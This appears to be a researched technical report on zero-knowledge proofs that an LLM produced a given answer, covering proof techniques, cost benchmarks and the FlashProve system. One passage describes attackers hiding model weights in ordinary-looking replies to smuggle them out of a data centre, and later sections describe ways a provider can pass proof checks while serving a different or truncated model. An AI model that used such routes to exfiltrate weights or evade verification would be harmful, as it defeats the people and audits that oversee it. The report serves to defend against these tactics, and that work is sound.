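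To prove that a function was computed correctly, the prover uses a table of its inputs and outputs. For ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the table contains pairs such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0) and (3, 3). The verifier picks a random α, which is used to combine each pair (x, y) into the single number x + αy. The prover can then run the same lookup argument as before. A false pair such as (−1, 1) becomes −1 + α, which matches an entry in the table only for a few values of α.

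Table size is the main limitation, because each extra bit of input doubles the table. If ReLU must also divide its input by 65,536, and the result can take 65,536 values, a single table would need 4.3 billion entries. Sun and colleagues split the input into a quotient and a remainder and use a table for each, which reduces the total to 131,072 entries. Peng and colleagues describe a similar method that splits large inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. It works for ReLU and for smooth activation functions such as GELU and the sigmoid.

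### Softmax

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The model scores each earlier token with a matrix product, and the softmax function turns a row of scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Every weight depends on the whole row, so a table would have to list every possible row, which is impossible. Sun and colleagues get around this by using the fact that subtracting the same number from every score leaves the weights unchanged. For the scores (2, 1, 0), the proof works as follows:

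1. The prover finds the number whose subtraction makes the exponentials add up to 1. Here it is 2.408, the logarithm of e² + e¹ + e⁰. The scores become −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408.
2. The exponentials of these numbers are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. They are already the softmax weights, so no division is necessary.
3. To prove each exponential, the prover splits the number into digits. For example, e^(−1.408) = e^(−1) · e^(−0.4) · e^(−0.008) = 0.368 · 0.670 · 0.992 = 0.245. Four tables of ten entries cover every number from 0 to −9.999, which would otherwise take one table of 10,000.
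4. The prover shows that the weights add up to 1, within a small tolerance for rounding.

The prover does not have to prove the logarithm, because a wrong value would change the sum of the weights. Subtracting 2 instead of 2.408, for example, would make the weights add up to 1.503 instead of 1.

The real system uses five tables with 65,536 entries each. Three of them cover digits so small that their exponentials are practically 1, so the prover only checks their range. The total output error is about 0.01, which Sun and colleagues compare to the rounding error of 16-bit floating-point numbers. However, the tolerance in the last step means the prover can subtract slightly different values and still pass the check. *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving that a provider fine-tuned a model correctly, also shifts the scores and multiplies exponentials from several tables.

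Other systems subtract the largest score and then divide. To prove that a score is the largest, the prover can show that it occurs in the row and use range checks to show that subtracting any other score from it gives a non-negative number. Wang then replaces powers of e with powers of 2. In the example above, e^(−1.408) is 2^(−2.031), or 2^(−2) · 2^(−0.031). Multiplying by the first factor is a shift by two binary places, so the table only has to cover the fractional part of the exponent. *NanoZK* (2026) stores the exponential at 1,024 points between −8 and 0 and interpolates linearly between them. It treats anything below −8 as −8, where the exponential is less than 0.00034.

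### Normalization, position and selection

Normalization layers keep a model's numbers in a manageable range. The common version divides each row by its root mean square, the square root of the average of the squared entries. Wang has the prover supply the root as an integer r and show that

r² ≤ Q + 1 < (r + 1)²

where Q is the average of the squares, rounded down, and the 1 guards against division by zero. For the row (300, 400), Q is 125,000 and r is 353, because 353² is 124,609 and 354² is 125,316. Sun and colleagues instead scale the number down and look up the reciprocal of its square root in a table.

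Rotary position encoding encodes each token's position in the text by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on that position. The sines and cosines of these angles don't depend on the prompt or the answer, so Wang computes them once and commits to them, which leaves only multiplications and additions to prove.

Some models also have to pick the highest scores from a list. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, has many sub-networks and sends each token through only the few with the highest scores. To prove this choice in Wang's method, the prover sorts the list. To show that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the original, the prover subtracts every entry in each list from the same random number and multiplies the results. If the random number is 10, the list (3, 1, 2) gives 7 · 9 · 8 = 504, and so does (1, 2, 3). The prover then shows that each entry in the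 sorted list is at least as large as the one before it.

### Proving a whole answer

A circuit that repeated the whole calculation for each token of a 500-token answer would process one token in the first run, two in the second and so on, for a total of 125,250 tokens, not counting the prompt. Servers avoid this by storing intermediate results and reusing them. If a circuit did the same, the prover would have to show that every value read from memory was the one stored there earlier.

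Gailly and colleagues explain that DeepProve avoids both problems by certifying the finished answer. In models of this kind, the scores at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so one pass over the complete text gives the model's prediction after every token. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes this property in its system for proving facts about a model's training. *VeriLLM* (2025), which has other computers recheck a provider's work, also uses it to avoid repeating the token-by-token stage.

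Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the answer is "Paris", followed by a full stop. The prover runs the whole sentence through the model once and proves the arithmetic. It then shows that "Paris" had the highest score after "is", and the full stop had the highest score after "Paris". If every token in the answer was the top choice given the text before it, then generating the answer token by token would have produced the same text, provided that a fixed rule settles ties. A token that was not the top choice fails the check at its own position, even if every later token was the top choice given the text before it.

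Checking the top choice would still take 128,256 comparisons per token for a model with Llama 3's vocabulary, or about 64 million for a 500-token answer.

Lagrange, the company behind DeepProve, first proved GPT-2 runs of 10 tokens and later runs of 1,024 tokens on the same hardware. It then added support for Google's Gemma 3, which uses rotary position encoding and root-mean-square normalization. Gailly and colleagues report that the proof for these models covers every step from the input tokens to the choice of the highest-scoring next token.

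### Sampled answers

A chat service that samples its tokens often outputs a token other than the top-scoring one. For each token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the next word is "blue" with probability 0.5, "grey" with 0.3 and "clear" with 0.2, then a number below 0.5 selects "blue", one from 0.5 to 0.8 selects "grey", and anything higher selects "clear".

Once the draw is fixed, a prover can prove this choice with two range checks, one for each end of the interval. What remains is to stop the provider from choosing a convenient draw. The provider can commit to a secret seed s before it sees the prompt, and the customer can send a random number c along with the prompt. The draw for token number t is then

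uₜ = H(s, c, t)

where H is a hash function whose output the software converts to a number between 0 and 1. The proof must also show that the seed matches its commitment and that the prover computed the hash correctly. The provider cannot try out seeds until it finds a favourable answer, because it has already committed to one. Even a provider who guessed the prompt in advance could not prepare a seed for it, because the draw also depends on c.

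A checker who knows the seed can also test sampled text without a cryptographic proof. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose this as a defence against attackers who disguise a model's weights as ordinary replies to smuggle them out of a data centre. Text that encodes weights would be highly suspicious, because the model would almost never have produced those tokens with that seed.

### How much accuracy the integer version loses

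Published measurements show small average losses from converting models to integers. Sun and colleagues compared perplexity before and after the conversion on C4, a dataset of web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to guessing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Original perplexity | Integer version |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 26.56 | 26.65 |
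| OPT-13B | 12.06 | 12.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.036 | 7.049 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.520 | 6.528 |

In a newer test, *NanoZK* replaced only the softmax in the smallest version of GPT-2, and the average prediction loss changed by less than 0.0001 per token. For DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues report a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% between the 12-bit integer version of GPT-2 and the floating-point original. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors (lists of numbers), and 100% means they point the same way. At 99.6%, two vectors of equal length still differ by about 9% of that length.

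None of these averages measures how often the integer version picks a different token. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer may change too.

The proof covers the integer version of the model, so the provider has to generate the answer with that version from the start. If the provider instead uses the floating-point model and tries to prove the answer afterwards, the integer version may select a different token at some step, and the honest answer then has no valid proof. Integer arithmetic also makes results exactly repeatable, whereas floating-point results can vary slightly between GPUs.

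Customers who do not ask for a proof may therefore receive answers from a slightly different model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) compares FlashProve's cost with that of serving the same model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, while the proof covers integer arithmetic. Converting a model to integers can also change more than the last digits of its weights. Wang stored DeepSeek-V3 as large integers, which increased its size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes, and still had to approximate extremely rare values that did not fit the integer range.

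A benchmark score for the floating-point model is therefore only indirect evidence about the integer model in the proof, and an auditor who relies on the proof would need to test the integer version. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) shows that rounding errors can also invalidate formal certificates of fairness or robustness.

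## What does it cost to produce and check a proof?

Producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, but checking it usually takes a few seconds or less. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 on 64 tokens on a server with 192 processor cores. Running the model took 94.55 milliseconds. Proving the result with zkGPT took 147.7 seconds, so the proving overhead, the ratio of proving time to running time, was about 1,560.

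Most papers highlight proving time, but a provider also has to commit to the weights and supply enough memory. The customer has to wait for the proof, download it and check it. These requirements grow at different rates, so a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each part costs

The provider commits to the weights once per version of the model, regardless of how many questions customers ask. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, zkLLM took 11.8 seconds to commit to a model with 125 million parameters and about 21 minutes for one with 13 billion. The time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. zkLLM's commitments are unusually large, at 1 megabyte for the small model and 10 megabytes for the large one.

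Proving time grows with both the model and the text. For a text of 2,048 tokens, zkLLM needed 74 seconds with the small model and 713 seconds with the large one. The large model has a hundred times as many parameters but took only about ten times as long, partly because large matrices use more of a GPU's capacity. A longer text reduces the time per token by spreading the fixed work on each weight matrix over more tokens. It also increases the time per token, because the work on attention grows with the square of the length. In one set of GPT-2 tests by Sanjaya and colleagues, the first effect was stronger, and the time fell from 0.48 seconds per token for 64 tokens to 0.39 for 256.

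Memory can be a stricter limit than time, because a prover that runs out of it produces no proof. The prover has to store the intermediate results of the whole calculation and the tables it uses for sum-check. GPT-2's weights occupy about half a gigabyte, but zkGPT's peak memory was 240.5 gigabytes for 64 tokens and 532.4 for 256. Other designs need much less memory. For example, zkLLM proved a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with 23 gigabytes, which fits on a single GPU.

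Proof size hardly changes with model size, but it varies widely between proof systems. zkLLM's proofs grew from 141 kilobytes for a 125-million-parameter model to 160 kilobytes for a 13-billion-parameter one. When Qu and colleagues compared proof systems on GPT-2, the proofs ranged from 7.8 kilobytes for ZKML to 6.85 gigabytes for an interactive scheme. Sending the largest proof would take about 110 seconds at the 500 megabits per second they assumed.

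A small proof can be slow to check. ZKML had the smallest proof in that comparison, but checking it took 12.1 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for zkGPT's 101-kilobyte proof. With zkLLM, checking time rose from 0.34 seconds for the smallest model to 3.7 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter one. Checking the larger model's proof was still about 190 times faster than making it.

The customer's delay is mainly proving time, plus any time spent in a queue. Extra machines shorten it only if they share the work on one proof. If ten machines each prove a different answer, ten times as many customers get proofs, but each waits just as long. *NanoZK* is meant for uses where a wait of minutes is acceptable, such as audit logs and medical or legal decisions, not for live conversation.

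### From small networks to 31 billion parameters

*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), from the startup Modulus Labs, reports the first systematic measurements. It compares the time and memory that six proof systems used on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 review of published figures, one small network ran in about 0.008 seconds and took 0.6 seconds to prove with zkCNN's method. Proving therefore took 75 times as long as running the network, although Cao and colleagues describe the overhead as roughly 1,000 times.

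In 2024, ZKML was the first system to prove GPT-2 inference. When Qu and colleagues ran it on 32 processor threads, it took 4,026 seconds (67 minutes). They also ran zkLLM, from the same year, which took 15.8 seconds on an A100 GPU. Their own system, zkGPT, published in 2025, took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor.

Models with billions of parameters were still very slow to prove at that time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that ZKTorch, a compiler that turns machine-learning models into proofs, took about 2,646 seconds per token on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Polyhedra's compiler, zkPyTorch, took 150 seconds per token on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 using a single processor core, but noze points out that its paper does not describe the experimental setup.

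Proving continued to get faster in 2026. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a talk in May, gives a proving time for GPT-2 of 1.5 seconds per token, down from 3,600 seconds three years earlier. At about the same time, Gailly and colleagues reported that DeepProve could prove 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, or 0.34 and 0.70 seconds per token. Checking took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

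The next large jump came from the startup Attestable. According to noze, the company published results in August 2026 for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The prover handled 53 tokens per second for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 tokens per second for four sequences of 4,000 tokens each. The total number of tokens is the same, so the shorter sequences were probably faster because they required less attention computation.

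Attestable calls these "alpha results". The prover accepts at most 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of what the model can handle, and replaces the numbers in matrix products with integers. As of 12 August, the company had not named its proof system, published the prover's memory use or total time per proof, or released anything that would let others repeat the measurements. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that by November, Anthropic's FlashProve had reached 110 tokens per second for a 400-billion-parameter model on one H100.

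| System | Year | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 2024 | GPT-2 | 32 CPU threads | 4,026 s per proof | 7.8 KB | 12.1 s |
| zkLLM | 2024 | GPT-2 | One A100 GPU | 15.8 s per proof | 126 KB | 0.54 s |
| zkLLM | 2024 | Llama-2 13B | One A100 GPU | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 188 KB | 3.95 s |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | 32 CPU threads | 21.8 s per proof | 101 KB | 0.35 s |
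| ZKTorch | 2025 | Llama-2 7B | – | 2,646 s per token | – | – |
| zkPyTorch | 2025 | Llama-3 8B | One CPU core | 150 s per token | – | – |
| DeepProve | 2026 | GPT-2 | – | 0.34 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | 2026 | Gemma 3 | – | 0.70 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| NanoZK | 2026 | One block of GPT-2 | GPU (projected) | 68 s per block | 6.9 KB per block | – |
| zkComposer | 2026 | GPT-2 | 192 CPU cores | 30.6 s for 64 tokens | 269 KB | 0.27 s |
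| Attestable | 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 0.02 s per token | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 s |

### Where the speed came from

Switching to sum-check brought one of the largest speedups. Even on a single thread and without its optimisations, zkGPT proved GPT-2 in 319.6 seconds, about 13 times faster than ZKML on 32 threads. Qu and colleagues explain that sum-check over circuit layers avoids the fast Fourier transforms used in ZKML's proof system, a computationally intensive step that converts polynomials from one form to another.

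Two further changes sped up the matrix products. Sum-check needs matrices whose sides are powers of two, so the prover pads them with zeros, which it can then skip. The remaining entries are small integers, so the prover can prepare many of the multiplications in advance. On one thread, these changes reduced the time for all of GPT-2's matrix products from 9.8 seconds to 1.5 seconds.

Rounding and non-linear functions then became the slowest parts to prove. zkGPT merges some successive rounding steps into one, so fewer numbers need range checks. This cut the time for lookup arguments from 22.4 seconds to 12.1, still more than half of the final total of 21.8 seconds. The speaker at the AViD workshop tackled the same problem with a way to prove exponentials in which the work grows more slowly than the size of the lookup table.

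Extra processor cores speed up proving only if they can work at the same time. Provers of this kind normally process the layers in order, and the threads must wait for one another at the end of each layer. zkGPT's prover commits to the rounded values between layers at the start, so it can process many layers in parallel. This reduced the time for the layer-by-layer sum-checks from 20.3 seconds to 5.7 seconds.

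Qu and colleagues put the A100 GPU at 312 trillion operations per second and their CPU at 10.2 trillion, yet zkLLM on the A100 was only about 28% faster than zkGPT on the CPU. They attribute the small difference to zkLLM's design, which proves the model's blocks one at a time and does more arithmetic for each matrix product.

Batching spreads the fixed work of proving over more tokens. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes how zkPyTorch proves many tokens of an answer in one proof instead of proving each separately.

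Splitting the model is another way to use more hardware. Sanjaya and colleagues divide GPT-2 into its 12 blocks of layers and proceed as follows:

1. The prover runs the model and commits to the numbers that pass from each block to the next.
2. It proves all the blocks at the same time, each on its own share of the processor cores.
3. The verifier checks every proof. Neighbouring proofs use the same commitment, so the prover cannot end one block with certain numbers and start the next with different ones.

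With 192 threads, the split reduced the proving time for 64 tokens from 147.7 seconds to 30.6. Without it, zkGPT took 160.5 seconds with 16 threads and still took 147.7 with 192, because the threads spent their time waiting for data from memory.

Splitting also adds work, because each extra boundary needs another commitment. Dividing the 64 tokens into two groups as well, for 24 parts in total, raised the time back to 43.3 seconds. Longer texts can benefit from more parts. With 256 tokens, 48 parts were faster than 12, but the proof grew from 336 kilobytes to about 2 megabytes and the checking time rose from 0.35 seconds to 2.9.

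The prover can also work through the 12 blocks one after another. For 64 tokens, this reduces the memory needed from 240.5 to 31.9 gigabytes, but it takes 288.5 seconds, about twice as long.

DeepProve can spread one proof over several machines, which also reduces the memory each machine needs. Gailly and colleagues report up to 1,855 tokens per minute with this method. The total computing does not fall by the same factor, so a provider that rents the machines pays for most of the speedup.

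### Why the figures are hard to compare

Some reported proving times cover only part of a model. *NanoZK*'s comparison table lists 43 seconds next to zkGPT's 21.8, but the 43 seconds are for one feed-forward layer, the part of a block that follows attention. The table also lists 68 seconds for a whole block. GPT-2 has 12 blocks, so proving them one after another would take about 14 minutes.

The 68 seconds are also a projection. *NanoZK* measured complete blocks only up to a width of 128, while GPT-2 has a width of 768. At a width of 256, a block needed more than the test machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. The projection extends the measured growth to GPT-2's width and assumes that a GPU would be 15 to 30 times faster than the processor. On the same basis, checking all 12 blocks would take about six minutes on one thread, even though the proofs total only 83 kilobytes.

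"Per token" can also mean different things. The matrices in the zkGPT tests correspond to an input of 32 tokens, so zkGPT's 21.8 seconds is 0.68 seconds per token if every input token counts. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, which makes it 21.8 seconds per token. Before accounting for any difference in hardware, DeepProve's 0.34 seconds is twice as fast as the first figure and about 60 times as fast as the second. Gailly and colleagues also describe zkLLM as covering only certain components, such as softmax, whereas its developers present it as a proof of the entire inference.

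Measured times for the same system can differ widely. Qu and colleagues measured 21.8 seconds for zkGPT, while Sanjaya and colleagues measured 147.7 seconds on a machine with 12 times as many cores. The second test used 64 tokens, which might explain a factor of two. Its timing also includes the commitment to the weights, which does not appear in Qu and colleagues' breakdown. A provider would commit to the weights only once, so including that step in every proof makes the system look slower than it would be in regular use.

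The same confusion can greatly inflate time estimates. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. The estimate comes from multiplying 986 seconds of commitment and 803 seconds of proving by 2,000. But the provider commits only once, and the 803 seconds cover a whole text of 2,048 tokens. The answer would therefore take about 16 minutes for the commitment and 13 minutes for the proof, plus the time to prove the choice of each token.

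### A 1,000-token answer

zkPyTorch takes 150 seconds per token on one core to prove inference for Llama-3 8B, so proving a 1,000-token answer would take almost 42 hours. Attestable's prover processes 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, so proving an answer of the same length would take 19 seconds. That is about 7,900 times faster, for a model with nearly four times as many parameters.

Most of that difference disappears when we account for hardware prices. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour and an H100 for $3, the zkPyTorch proof would cost about $1.67 and the Attestable proof about 1.6 cents, a factor of roughly 100. If zkPyTorch could prove every token independently, 1,000 cores would finish in two and a half minutes for the same $1.67.

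Both estimates assume that the proving time per token is the same at any length. Attestable measured its speed on a 16,000-token sequence, and a shorter text may take longer per token because fewer tokens share the fixed work on the weights. The proof must also cover the prompt. If the customer had sent a 3,000-token contract with the question, the proof would have to cover 4,000 tokens, and Attestable's prover would take 75 seconds at the same speed.

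## How does FlashProve prove answers from a 400-billion-parameter model?

FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare published on 2 November 2026. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, 13 times as many as Gemma 4 31B. The proofs are zero-knowledge, and the code is public. Anthropic lists several possible applications, including consumer products and checks on whether companies comply with limits on AI development.

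### Committing to the weights

In the offline phase, the provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them, which takes about 39 minutes for Maverick. The team started from a third party's version of the model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and converted it to integer arithmetic. According to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese article on the technical report, the provider stores about 2.15 gigabytes of files from this phase. Each customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, including the commitment and two supporting proofs.

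One commitment covers about 16 million requests. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, gives the exact limit as 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

The limit exists because the commitment has to hide the weights. Each batch of proofs reveals a few values from the encoded weights, which the verifier checks against the commitment. The encoding includes random numbers that keep these values from exposing the weights, but they can protect only a limited number of values. Suppose the secret is 7 and the encoding is f(X) = 7 + 5X, where 5 is the random number. Someone who sees only f(1) = 12 learns nothing about the secret, because any secret would give 12 with the right random number. Seeing f(2) = 17 as well would let them work out both numbers. A real encoding uses far more random numbers, so it can safely reveal many more values.

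At the measured speed, one GPU would take almost five years to reach the limit, and a hundred GPUs would take less than three weeks. Once it reached the limit, the provider would have to make a new commitment. A provider that proved every request separately would use up a whole batch on each one, so its commitment would cover only 688,127 requests.

### Proving a request

In the online phase, the provider answers the customer as usual and saves the prompt and reply. Separate hardware then runs that text through the integer model, records the whole calculation and produces the proof from that record.

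FlashProve is a hash-based proof system, like those that use FRI. It is built on an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover writes very long messages and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen positions. Merkle trees keep the proof short by letting the prover reveal only those positions. FlashProve targets 128-bit security, meaning a forger would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

The proof hides the weights and all intermediate results, but not the model's architecture.

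By default, each proof checks only one output token and shows that it had the highest score after the preceding text. A second setting checks every token of a stored reply, but Solberg notes that its test is looser, so a token can pass without being the model's top choice.

### Where the speed comes from

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks one of 128 sub-networks, or experts, for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. FlashProve's calculation record contains only the experts that ran, so the prover's work grows with the number of active parameters, not the total.

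The proof must also show that the router picked the right expert. Otherwise, a provider could save memory by keeping one expert per layer and sending every token to it. The proof does this without revealing the choice, which depends on the weights and could leak information about them.

FlashProve's second source of speed is proving finished answers in batches. Like DeepProve, it runs the whole text through the model in one pass, as a model does when it reads a prompt (the prefill stage). It can combine up to 64 requests in one batch. The GPU works on parts of several proofs at the same time, and all the requests share the values that the prover reveals from the encoded weights.

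The third is streaming, which lets a provider run the prover on a single GPU. The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, far more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, so FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the GPU one segment at a time. It needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

The prover still has to load nearly all of the weights for each batch, even though each token uses only a small fraction of them. If the router spread 1,024 tokens evenly over 128 experts, each expert would receive eight tokens. With larger batches, the prover can therefore use each segment it loads for more tokens.

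### Throughput and waiting time

The team measured FlashProve on one H100 and 24 processor cores, with requests of 1,024 tokens each. The throughput figures in the table come from the project's performance guide, as Razzaq reports them. The times for batches of 1 and 64 follow from the throughput.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
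| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 to 226 s | 9.3 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 532 s | 8.3 s |

A batch of 24 takes almost four times as long as a single request but produces 24 times as many proofs. The first two rows fit a fixed time of about 52 seconds per batch, plus 7 seconds for each request. With 24 requests, the fixed time is only about 2 seconds per request, so larger batches bring little further benefit. Going from 24 to 64 requests raises throughput by 11% but more than doubles the wait, and according to the performance guide, batches of 64 are unreliable on 80-gigabyte GPUs.

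Whether batching gets customers their proofs sooner depends on how many requests are waiting. A single request takes 59 seconds to prove alone. If 24 requests arrive together and the prover handles them one by one, the last customer waits more than 23 minutes. If the prover batches them, all 24 customers get their proofs in under four minutes, and only the first three would have been served sooner one by one.

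When requests arrive gradually, customers also wait for the batch to fill. With one request every ten seconds, the first customer waits 230 seconds for the other 23 requests and then about 223 seconds for the proof, or seven and a half minutes in total. Proving each request separately would take 59 seconds, so one GPU could not keep up.

The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second counts every token in the text, including the prompt. Under the default setting, a batch of 24 proofs checks only 24 output tokens, or one every nine seconds. 孙 reports that the team also tested the setting that checks the whole reply and found no measurable difference in proving time. With that setting, the proofs checked about 39 reply tokens per second.

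### The cost compared with ordinary serving

For comparison, the team ran an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. For a batch of 24 requests, FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM. At the heaviest load tested, it needed about 94 times as much.

The ratio rose under the heavier load because vLLM uses GPUs more efficiently when it has more requests to process, not because the prover slowed down. With the prover at 111 tokens per second, a ratio of 72 implies that vLLM processed about 8,000 tokens per second on each GPU, and a ratio of 94 implies more than 10,000. The ratio would be higher still against better-optimised serving software, reaching about 190 if a provider's own software were twice as fast as vLLM at its best.

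However, the comparison includes only the prefill stage of ordinary serving. Writing a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead would be lower if the comparison also included writing a long reply.

At $3 an hour for the H100 and 4 cents for each processor core, proving a request costs about 1 cent in a batch of 24 and about 6 cents on its own. A customer might pay that to check an important answer, but a provider that proved every request would need about 70 to 95 proving GPUs for each GPU it uses for prefill. 孙 quotes a reader who asked who would be willing to pay such a price.

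### Checking the proof

A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes. The customer can check it without a GPU, in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop would probably be almost as fast as a server.

The only earlier proof of the same model was far less practical. 孙 reports that the open-source system VerInf took about 14.3 hours to prove a run of 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's, and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. The two systems ran on different hardware and proved somewhat different statements, so the comparison is only rough.

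### Two verifiers and a formal proof

FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs. One is written in C++ for everyday use. The other is slow and serves as a reference for the first. It is written in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

The team used Lean to prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge. They also proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ verifier has no such proof, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. This is good evidence that the C++ version works, though tests could miss an error that only a specially constructed false proof would trigger. A customer with a lot at stake could run the Lean verifier as well.

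Formal verification was especially useful because Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped build the system. According to Constantin, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean because people can find it hard to audit Claude's choices. A reviewer does not have to follow every step of a Lean proof, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The reviewer still has to check that the theorem describes the system people run, because Lean can confirm only that the conclusion follows from its assumptions. Pogorelec explains that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and Anthropic does not promise that all three match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, and the team provides an interactive visualizer to help with this.

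None of the prover has been formally verified. This is a greater risk to the provider than to customers, because a correct verifier rejects false statements no matter how the prover works, but a mistake in the prover could leak information about the weights, for example by reusing random numbers that are supposed to hide them.

### Limits

The prompt and reply together can contain at most 1,024 tokens, so a law firm could not get a proof for the summary of a 3,000-token contract, let alone for a long conversation or a session with a software agent. A higher limit would also increase the computation needed to prove each token, because attention would take up more of the work. In Solberg's system, attention accounts for about half of the work at 16,384 tokens.

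The proof covers the integer model, whose top choice of token differed from that of the original 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of Wikipedia text. If such differences occurred independently at the lower rate, the two models would agree on every token of a ten-token reply about half the time, and on every token of a 100-token reply less than one time in a thousand. FlashProve does not test how these differences affect scores on standard benchmarks.

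FlashProve also does not check random sampling. Solberg points out that a provider can cut a reply short and obtain a valid proof for the shorter version.

The proof arrives after the answer, so it cannot prevent immediate harm. If an attacker has tampered with a reply, the customer may read or act on it minutes before the check fails. Any secret information in the reply will already have leaked by then.

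Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

### Responses from other researchers

Two independent researchers published alternatives within the same month. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that FlashProve's main problem is that it proves an integer substitute for the model that providers actually serve. The paper adds that an honest provider's failures to produce a proof can leak information, because whether a proof is possible depends on hidden values inside the model.

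Song's system leaves the provider's normal floating-point software unchanged. It records the calculation and proves randomly chosen parts of it, allowing for small rounding differences. Its guarantee is weaker, because with the default settings a provider could get almost half of the computation wrong in every response and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch cheaper models and heavier quantization, which usually affect most or all of the computation. The demonstrations so far also use much smaller models than Maverick. For one with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

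Solberg keeps the integer approach but extends the proof in Sable to cover every token of the reply, the random sampling and the stopping rule, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. However, Sable's proofs are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's and are not zero-knowledge, so Sable is currently suitable only for models whose weights are public.

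## What does a valid proof say about which model answered?

A valid proof shows that an answer matches the weights behind a particular commitment. It does not show that those weights are any good, that they belong to the product the customer paid for, or that anyone has tested them. A provider could commit to a small, cheap model, sell it as its flagship, and still supply a valid proof with every answer. To learn which model answered, a customer needs a trustworthy link between the commitment and a known or tested model.

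### The statement, clause by clause

The statement proved is that the prover knows weights W that open the commitment c, and that architecture A with these weights turns input x into output y.

A prover can know a model's weights without having used them to write the answer. Song describes FlashProve-Next as proving that the prover has a valid record of the calculation, not which GPU ran it. For example, a small model could draft a reply, and the large model could then check the draft in a single pass. If every token is the large model's top choice, the text is exactly what the large model would have written, so the customer is no worse off. Providers already use this technique, called speculative decoding, to answer faster.

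A basic proof also has no date, so a provider could answer a question with a stored reply and its old proof. If the model always picks the top token, a new run would give the same text anyway. But if it samples at random, a customer who asks again hoping for a different answer could get the old one. Song's system prevents this by including a new random number from the customer in each request.

The commitment c is a number that doesn't include the model's name, version or test scores. For an open model, anyone with the weights can recompute c and check that it matches, if the provider publishes any random values it used and the exact method for converting the weights to integers. One person can do this for all customers. For a secret model, customers must rely on the provider's claim about which model c represents, unless someone they trust has examined that model.

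*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) found that a valid proof does not show that the provider spent the amount of computation implied by its declared architecture A, which fixes the number and size of the layers. Public weights or a reference commitment from a trusted source avoid this problem by tying the proof to a known model. Without either, a price or legal threshold based on model size needs evidence beyond the proof. Test results for the model behind c remain valid whatever its size.

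The input x and output y are just sequences of tokens. The proof does not show that y is true or cover anything that happened before x reached the model or after y left it.

### From a commitment to a tested model

Developers often have outside auditors test a model before release. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that no outsider can currently confirm that the system they are using is the one that was audited. Pogorelec notes that auditors also cannot confirm that the company serves the model they tested.

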